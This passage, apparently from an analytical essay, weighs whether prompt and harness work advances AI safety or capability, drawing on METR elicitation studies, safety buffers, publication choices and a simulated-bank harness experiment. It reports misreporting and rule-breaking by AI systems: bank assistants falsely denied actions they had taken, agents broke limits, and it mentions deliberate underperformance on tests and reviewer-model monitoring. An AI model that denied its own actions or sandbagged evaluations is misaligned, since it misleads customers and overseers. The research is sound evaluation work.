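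A stronger model that is right 90% of the time and always claims to be certain has a penalty of 0.01 + 0.09, or 0.10. It scores far better than the 70% model with the new prompt, even though its confidence is further from its accuracy. This is why the Brier score follows accuracy so closely across models. Ren and colleagues accept that the score may still isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model.

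They nevertheless object to relying on a rule that researchers hold the model constant, because people tend to ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but it doesn't justify judging a particular prompt by a correlation between models when one can test the prompt itself.

### A direct test

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure both the improvement in their safety goal and any effect on general capabilities. Applied to prompts, this means running one model twice, with the same settings and questions, and changing only the prompt. If S is the safety score and G the general score, then

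ΔS = S(new prompt) − S(default prompt)

ΔG = G(new prompt) − G(default prompt)

Any test of a prompt should compare it with a sensible default. *SEDATE* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for an intervention on selected neurons that reduces harmful output. It tests seven models with and without the intervention on five general benchmarks, including mathematics and summarising.

A two-score test has to guard against prompts that raise the safety score by making the model less useful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) points out that evaluators have usually counted a refusal to answer a harmful question as safe. A prompt telling the model to refuse everything would therefore get a perfect safety score, and only a drop in the general score would reveal the problem. R-Judge has a similar weakness, because a model that calls every record unsafe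 gets 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored. One sentence in a prompt telling the lowest-scoring model to do this could raise its score from 0.30 to 0.69 while making it useless as a judge.

The table shows the test applied to four prompts, with invented numbers. The general reasoning prompt tells the model to plan and check its work. The confidence prompt tells it to state how likely each answer is to be right. The system prompt limits which files and accounts an agent may touch. The evaluator's prompt contains detailed advice on one kind of hacking task. The safety score combines calibration with how well the model stays within limits, and a separate hacking score measures one dangerous ability.

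| Prompt | Safety score | General score | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| General reasoning | 63 | 75 | 24 |
| Calibrated confidence | 68 | 70 | 20 |
| Limits on an agent | 70 | 67 | 18 |
| Evaluator's task prompt | 60 | 70 | 45 |

The confidence prompt raises safety by 8 points without changing general capabilities, the same pattern as model B. The limits raise safety by 10 points but lower general capabilities by 3. The reasoning prompt improves both, like model C.

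To find out whether the reasoning prompt makes the model safer than its extra capability would lead us to expect, we can bring the comparison between models back in. Suppose that, across many models, each extra general point usually comes with 0.6 safety points. Then

extra safety = ΔS − 0.6 × ΔG

The reasoning prompt scores 3 − 3 = 0, so its safety gain is what a more capable model would have shown anyway. The confidence prompt scores 8 and the limits score 11.8. Hendrycks and Mazeika make a similar comparison for anomaly detection, the task of spotting unusual inputs. They plot anomaly detection performance against ordinary accuracy for many models and check whether a method does better than its accuracy would predict. The weak point is the 0.6, which could change a lot with the choice of models, as the R-Judge correlations did.

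Reporting both ΔS and ΔG is more useful than reporting their ratio. The ratio would be undefined for the confidence prompt, where ΔG is zero, and negative for the limits, even though that result is good.

Showing that a prompt has no effect on general capabilities also takes a lot of data. Suppose that on 1,000 general questions a prompt corrects 40 wrong answers and makes 30 right answers wrong. The score rises by 1 point, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 2.6, so the real effect could easily be a small loss or a gain of more than 2 points. If the prompt still changed 7% of outcomes but had no overall effect, ruling out a change of more than 1 point would take roughly 2,700 questions. Researchers who test a few hundred questions and report no capability externality have ruled out only large effects.

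### Four prompts under every criterion

The next table applies each criterion to the same prompts. It uses the invented results for the effect on capabilities, but the correlations are real results for related benchmarks. The correlations for the agent's limits come from instruction-following tests by Ren and colleagues, who found 58% for simple instructions, such as a word count, and 16% for keeping to rules while a user tries to get around them.

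| Prompt | Purpose | Effect on capabilities | Related benchmarks' correlation | Order of arrival | Done anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | Could be either | Capability | High | Speeds up defences and dangers | Yes |
| Calibrated confidence | Safety | Safety | 20% or 96%, depending on the measure | Favours defence | Partly |
| Limits on an agent | Safety | Safety, at some cost | 16% to 58% | Favours defence, unless agents spread sooner | Mostly |
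| Evaluator's task prompt | Safety | None | −81% to −88% | Depends on who gets it first | Probably not |

The evaluator's prompt causes the widest disagreement. Its purpose is safety, and it leaves the safety and general scores unchanged, but it more than doubles the hacking score. It helps defence if the developer gets it first and adds protections, but it helps attackers if the evaluator publishes it while the model is freely available. Capability researchers probably wouldn't have written it, so the evaluator deserves more of the credit or blame. This case is a strong reason to test for the relevant dangerous ability alongside the two scores, and to decide whether to publish separately from whether to do the research.

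By most of the criteria, a general reasoning prompt is capability work. Only its purpose could make it safety work, for example if someone wrote it to make AI systems better at alignment research. The case for safety work is strongest for the confidence prompt, at least if accuracy really stays the same.

The limits on an agent are harder to classify. By the invented scores, they are a safety measure with a small downside. But the checklist in *X-Risk Analysis* lists "executing clear instructions" and helpfulness as general capabilities, and an agent that obeys its limits is following clear instructions. Under a strict reading of the checklist, many ordinary system prompts would count as capability work.

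### When reliability is both

This last example reflects the objection that reliability is both safety and capability, so nobody can separate the two. Companies and people worried about accidents both want an agent that doesn't delete customer records by mistake.

Counting violations separately from completed tasks can sometimes distinguish a safety improvement from a capability improvement, a difference that a single pass rate would hide. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It completes 70 within its limits, completes 10 by breaking them, and fails at 20. One prompt makes it stop and ask for permission in the 10 cases where it would have broken the limits, so violations fall from 10 to 0 and completed tasks fall from 80 to 70. Another prompt helps it finish, within its limits, 10 of the tasks it used to fail, so completed tasks rise from 80 to 90 and violations stay at 10. Someone might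 describe either prompt as making the agent "more reliable", but the first improves safety and the second improves capability.

Safety and capability are harder to separate in other cases. Calibrated confidence helps a doctor decide when to check an answer, but it would also have helped the novices in the biology study, who often couldn't tell when to trust the models. The confidence prompt doesn't change the model's accuracy, but it increases what people can do with the model. The objection is right in such cases, because practical capability can rise even when ΔG is low.

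Greater reliability can also lead people to use a system more. Suppose an agent causes one serious accident in every 1,000 uses, and a better system prompt reduces this to one in 10,000. Companies then trust it with more work, and its use rises from 1,000 to 20,000 times a month. The agent is ten times safer per use, but accidents rise from one a month to two. Tests of the model alone can't show whether the prompt made people safer overall, because that also depends on how much of the extra use would have happened without the prompt and how dangerous the alternatives were.

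## Prompt work done for the sake of safety

Premise 5 holds that the safety benefits of prompt work do not outweigh the risk it adds. Two existing practices are relevant to this premise. Evaluators look for prompts that show how dangerous a model could become, and companies use prompts and harnesses to make models more honest or better at following rules. Safety and capability conflict more in the evaluators' work, because evaluators raise a model's performance on purpose.

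### How a weak prompt gives false reassurance

Suppose a developer has promised extra protections for any model that solves half the tasks in a hacking test. Its evaluators use a bare prompt, the model solves 35%, and the company releases it without the protections. Someone outside the company later gets 55% from the same model with a better prompt and better tools. Elicitation mistakes, such as a clumsy prompt or a broken tool, usually make a model look less capable than it is.

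Evaluators can easily underestimate a model. In its 2024 experiments with GPT-4, METR wrote a very simple agent with a short prompt and two tools. The same model did noticeably worse in AutoGPT and in another agent built from open-source parts, so an evaluator who had used either of those would have underestimated GPT-4.

The AI Security Institute tries to prevent this with a standard procedure. Its researchers choose a baseline, run a pilot study, guard against test answers leaking into the material they use for tuning, and fix egregious failures before they trust a low score. They record techniques that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them. They also match the test to the attacker, because attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A novice may have only a chat window, while a well-funded group could run several copies of a model that criticise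 one another's work.

In February, METR (2026) checked whether its harnesses were limiting models' performance. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It mostly uses two harnesses. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals before the program carries out the best one. METR had not tuned either harness to any one company's models. Claude Code and Codex, by contrast, come from model developers, who have optimised them for their own models and given them far more elaborate prompts.

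The commercial products, Claude Code and Codex, did no better than ReAct and Triframe. METR resampled its results many times and compared the models' time horizons in each harness. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

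To give the commercial harnesses a fair trial, METR read the records of tasks on which they had done much worse than its own harness, and found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. It also raised the limit for Opus in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, which barely changed the result. METR still thinks a little more prompting, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might have helped moderately. Both products are also designed to work with a user present. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, though there was no user, and Opus in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway.

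This check answers a common complaint, made in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, that METR's chart misses real progress because METR never runs models in Claude Code or Codex. METR had run both, and using them made no detectable difference for these two models. Liu and Han's comparison of Claude Code with a minimal harness suggests the same.

Evaluators can also get help from the developer. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the Codex harness and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual safeguards. An evaluator with this kind of help has less need to invent its own techniques, but it gives up some independence. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

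### Allowing for techniques that nobody has found yet

Even a perfect test covers only the techniques that exist when it is run. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests. The table gives four of the seven.

| Framework | How evaluators draw out abilities | What happens after the test |
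|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Remove safety training that could hide abilities, and consider harnesses, fine-tuning and expert prompts | Full reassessment once six months of elicitation improvements have built up |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Use the highest settings, a version that rarely refuses and the best available harnesses | Treat the result as a lower bound, and review it if access to the model changes significantly |
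| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Use harnesses like those that people will probably build around the model | New assessment for later versions that are materially better |
| Amazon | Run "maximal capability evaluations" | New tests before any major update |

Most of these rules require retesting only after the developer does something, such as updating the model or opening it to fine-tuning. A stranger who posts a powerful prompt online changes neither the model nor its terms of access. Only Anthropic's rule would clearly have covered this case, because it was triggered by the passage of time. Anthropic explained that it measured elicitation improvements in months because it had no better way to measure their effect. It replaced version 2.2 of its policy in February 2026.

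The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" from its signatories. That is a demanding standard, but the state of the art advances, so a developer could meet it at release and still have an out-of-date result a year later.

Open models are the hardest case, because no developer can try everything that others might do with the weights after release. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests forecasting improvements and monitoring whether the forecast holds. The developer would repeat its elicitation on a fixed set-up that is at least as favourable to an attacker as real conditions. This would show if a model had become more dangerous, but the developer still couldn't recall the weights.

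Davidson and colleagues propose a simpler precaution, a safety buffer in which protections start below the hazardous level. They suggest that developers could apply it by making tests easier to pass, and cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

If the real concern is a model that succeeds half the time, a 10% pass mark leaves room for later techniques to multiply the odds of success by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1, before the model reaches that level. Some of that room disappears if an attacker can recognise a success and retry, because ten tries at 10% already give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰) without any new technique.

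METR's 2024 figures give a rough idea of how large a buffer might need to be. METR's work on prompts, tools and selection added 8 percentage points to GPT-4's score, while OpenAI's post-training had added 26. If a score of 60 is hazardous, protections would start at 52 for a finished model and at 26 for one without post-training, because it could still gain from both. These numbers are not suitable for direct use, since they come from one old model on moderately easy tasks that METR did not choose for their danger.

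Measurement error alone can make a wide safety margin necessary. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR still judged the model low-risk for the two dangers it was considering, automated AI research and a model that copies itself and operates outside human control. With a range that wide, such a judgement is safe only if the dangerous level is far above 350 minutes.

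A wide buffer also restricts models that would never have become hazardous. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could use a smaller buffer and test less exhaustively if they monitored how customers use the model and stopped risky enhancements as they appeared. This requires the developer to keep the weights private.

The buffer matters to premise 5 because it can partly replace elicitation. A developer that leaves a 20-point buffer has less need to search for the prompt that adds the last five points, so it can gain some safety without doing capability work. But someone has to estimate how large the buffer should be, and the obvious way is to elicit as much capability as possible from at least a few models. Using older models would lower the risk, although techniques that improve old models may also improve new ones.

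### The evaluators' dilemma

Alfour argues that evaluators such as METR have no good option, because they either miss abilities or do capability work in public. He adds that a reassuring result would mean something only if evaluators were better at elicitation than both today's engineers and those of the next two, five or ten years.

The usual reply is that evaluators have added little compared with developers. The main evidence is METR's 2024 experiment, which used 195 tasks. With the same basic agent, the score rose from about 5% for GPT-4 with only pre-training to 30% for the version OpenAI released in June 2023. METR then spent considerable effort on better prompts, tools for browsing and editing files, and a system for choosing actions. At each step, the model proposed eight actions and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. These changes raised the score from 30%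 to 38%, a difference that could have been due to chance. OpenAI's post-training raised the score about as much as switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did.

The comparison probably overstates how much OpenAI's training contributed. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the model without post-training, and a better prompt would have narrowed the gap. The comparison may also understate METR's contribution, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left many obvious techniques untried. It expected "substantial headroom to remain". The experiment is also more than two years old, but the results with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in February 2026 fit the same pattern. If Claude Code and Codex do no better than METR's simple loop, that loop contains nothing that would help the companies.

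One reason for evaluators to pursue such small gains is that avoiding a bad test is worth far more than improving a good one. An evaluator who relied on an AutoGPT-style agent, or on a program that rejects answers with stray spaces, could badly misjudge a model. Fixing the fault makes the estimate much more accurate and teaches other developers almost nothing, since their own products never had that fault. Much of the safety value of careful elicitation therefore comes without advancing capabilities elsewhere, and Alfour's dilemma doesn't apply to that part.

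His dilemma is more serious for abilities that developers have no reason to improve. METR acknowledged that dangerous tasks might be further from what OpenAI had trained for, which would leave more easy gains. Something similar happened on a harmless task, when Anthropic had Claude run a small shop and attributed many of its mistakes to a lack of careful prompts and convenient tools. If a dangerous task had been as neglected, an evaluator could find a large gain that nobody else had found, and would then have to decide what to do with it.

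### Publishing results, tests or prompts

Doing prompt work and publishing it are separate decisions. An evaluator can publish the results and keep the prompts private, publish the test without the agent that did best on it, or publish everything.

When METR was still called ARC Evals, it chose something close to the first. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 and Claude left out the transcripts, the details of the agents and any detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. Paul Christiano, who had helped start the project, wrote at the team's request that it should eventually share considerably more. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration it causes.

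Christiano argued that people who build language models already have a feel for what the models can do, so a published evaluation mainly informs governments, the public and researchers in other fields. He thought that policy responds strongly to clear evidence about capabilities. Developers also need this evidence, because even a cautious company can fail if it wrongly believes that its model can't tell a test from real use. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the overall risk by tens of percent.

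Even if Christiano's guess is right and sharing in general brings 5 to 10 times as much benefit as harm, an evaluator could still be right to keep a prompt private. Suppose that publishing everything brings a benefit of 7 and a harm of 1, for a net value of 6. If publishing only the results brings 90% of the benefit and 20% of the harm, its net value is 6.3 − 0.2 = 6.1, which is slightly higher. These percentages are invented, and Christiano's guess doesn't give separate figures for prompts and results.

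One forum commenter recommended the middle option, which is to release the evaluation but not the agent. Releasing the evaluation lets laboratories test their own models and helps other researchers write new tests, and the commenter thought this brings most of the benefits without giving anyone a state-of-the-art agent. Another commenter discussed the possibility that an odd prompt could get dangerous biological help from an old model, and wanted to tell policymakers about the ability but keep the prompt secret.

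Secrecy about prompts makes results harder to check. If an evaluator reports that a model can't do something and withholds the prompt, nobody else can tell whether the prompt was any good. Publishing the prompt matters less when the evaluator finds a danger, because the developer can repeat the test privately. There is therefore a case for being more open about the methods behind reassuring results than about those behind alarming ones.

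Safety testers have become more open about their methods since 2023. In 2024, METR linked to the code for the two simplest of the four agents in its experiments, and released a guide with tasks, an example protocol and advice on elicitation gaps. METR's *Featured Research* now lists an open-source platform for running agent evaluations and a dataset of behaviour that undermines tests, such as deliberate underperformance. The AI Security Institute has published its checklist. Publishing general-purpose methods like these seems to add little risk, because millions of people can already use commercial agents that do the same things. That reasoning doesn't apply to a prompt that unlocks one dangerous ability, particularly in an open model.

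### Prompts and harnesses that change conduct

The other practice is to change what a model reads and who checks its actions in order to make it safer. A bank might do this to get its customer service model to follow the rules. According to Huyut's summary, recent studies differ on how much such changes matter. Gringras tested six models directly and in three harnesses, and the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores, although one design lowered scores by 7.3 points. On SABER, a benchmark for coding agents, rates of harmful violations were nearly identical in three harnesses. Ahn and Kim found that an added guardrail blocked violations but also made an agent refuse tasks it should have done.

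*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in a simulated bank. The bank's manual had forty sections, and many of its rules paraphrased European law. For example, customers could withdraw from a consumer loan within 14 days, and the assistant had to check whether a payee was on a screening list before sending money. Four open models each handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses, for 3,120 conversations in total. If a rule required a refusal, the customer asked again for an exception. A program scored what the assistant did, counting forbidden actions (violations) separately from failures to do something required (over-refusals).

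- In the *pipeline*, the bank's software looked everything up in advance, and the model returned a list of actions and a message to the customer.
- In the *tool loop*, the model made its own lookups one at a time, with the whole manual in its prompt.
- In *policy by search*, the model had to search for the relevant part of the manual.
- In *long memory*, the prompt also contained eighty harmless entries from the customer's history.
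- In the *reviewer* harness, a second copy of the same model approved or blocked each action and message.

The last four all use the tool loop, so each of the other three can be compared directly with the tool loop alone. The table shows the percentage of cases with neither a violation nor an over-refusal.

| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Policy by search | Long memory | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
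| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 91.7 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| All four | 90.5 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 92.1 |

Each figure for a single model is uncertain by about 5 points either way. Qwen was the best of the four with the reviewer and the worst when it had to search for the rules. The harness made no detectable difference to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The difference in the harness's effect between models fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). In an earlier pilot with a shorter manual and simpler requests, every harness scored at least 97%, so differences in conduct appeared only when the work was harder.

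The reviewer result best supports rejecting premise 5. Compared with the tool loop, the reviewer cut violations by a third, from 9.6% to 6.4%. Over-refusals also fell, from 1.6% to 1.4%, so the assistant did not become safer by doing less. However, the model had to process about 1.8 times as much input text. The result may not hold elsewhere, since Huyut cites a mathematics study in which a reviewer of this kind rejected 35% of correct answers.

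The reviewer could also count as a capability technique, because its design is close to the parts of METR's agents that rate proposed actions, which METR built to raise performance. The bank study has no general benchmark, so it can't show whether the reviewer would improve unrelated work. But such components are already common, and METR saw only modest gains on general tasks from the elaborate agents that included them. Using one to enforce a bank's rules therefore seems to add very little to anyone's capabilities.

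Changes to the text in the prompt had smaller effects. The long customer history raised violations from 9.6% to 11.1%, a small but probably real effect. Taking the manual out of the prompt raised them to 11.5%, which could be chance. But violations reached 17.1% when the model's searches missed the relevant section, compared with 10.3% when they found it. Huyut also put the assistant under direct pressure in half of the cases. The system prompt stated that the bank judged the assistant on satisfaction and sales, and the customer threatened to leave. Violations rose from 8.8% to 9.7%, which could also be chance. He notes that another study found larger effects on purchasing agents under stronger pressure.

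No harness fixed the errors on rules that required counting days. The assistant handled only 67% of loan withdrawals correctly with or without the reviewer, probably because both copies of the model got the date arithmetic wrong in the same way. Huyut had switched off the models' reasoning modes, and he thinks reasoning models might close this gap. If so, a gain in capability would also make the assistant better at following rules. The bank could get the same benefit without a better model by using a few lines of ordinary code to count the days.

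The study also found that in 26% of the violations, the assistant falsely told the customer that it hadn't done what it had just done. Typically, it processed a late withdrawal from a loan and then, when the customer asked for an exception, replied that the deadline had passed. Two of the four models in the study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, also served as the judges that identified these cases. Huyut checked 100 conversations blind and mostly agreed with them. The scripted request for an exception may have prompted the denials, so the true rate could be lower. But the assistants almost never claimed to have done something they hadn't.

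False denials were most common in the pipeline, at 41% of violations. The model had to write its list of actions before its message there, and in several cases it identified its date error halfway through the message, when the withdrawal was already on the list. Asking for the calculation first might prevent some of these errors, but Huyut did not test this. Anyone who judged a new prompt by reading the conversations would have counted these cases as correct refusals, and could have adopted a prompt that made the assistant sound more careful while it broke the same rules.
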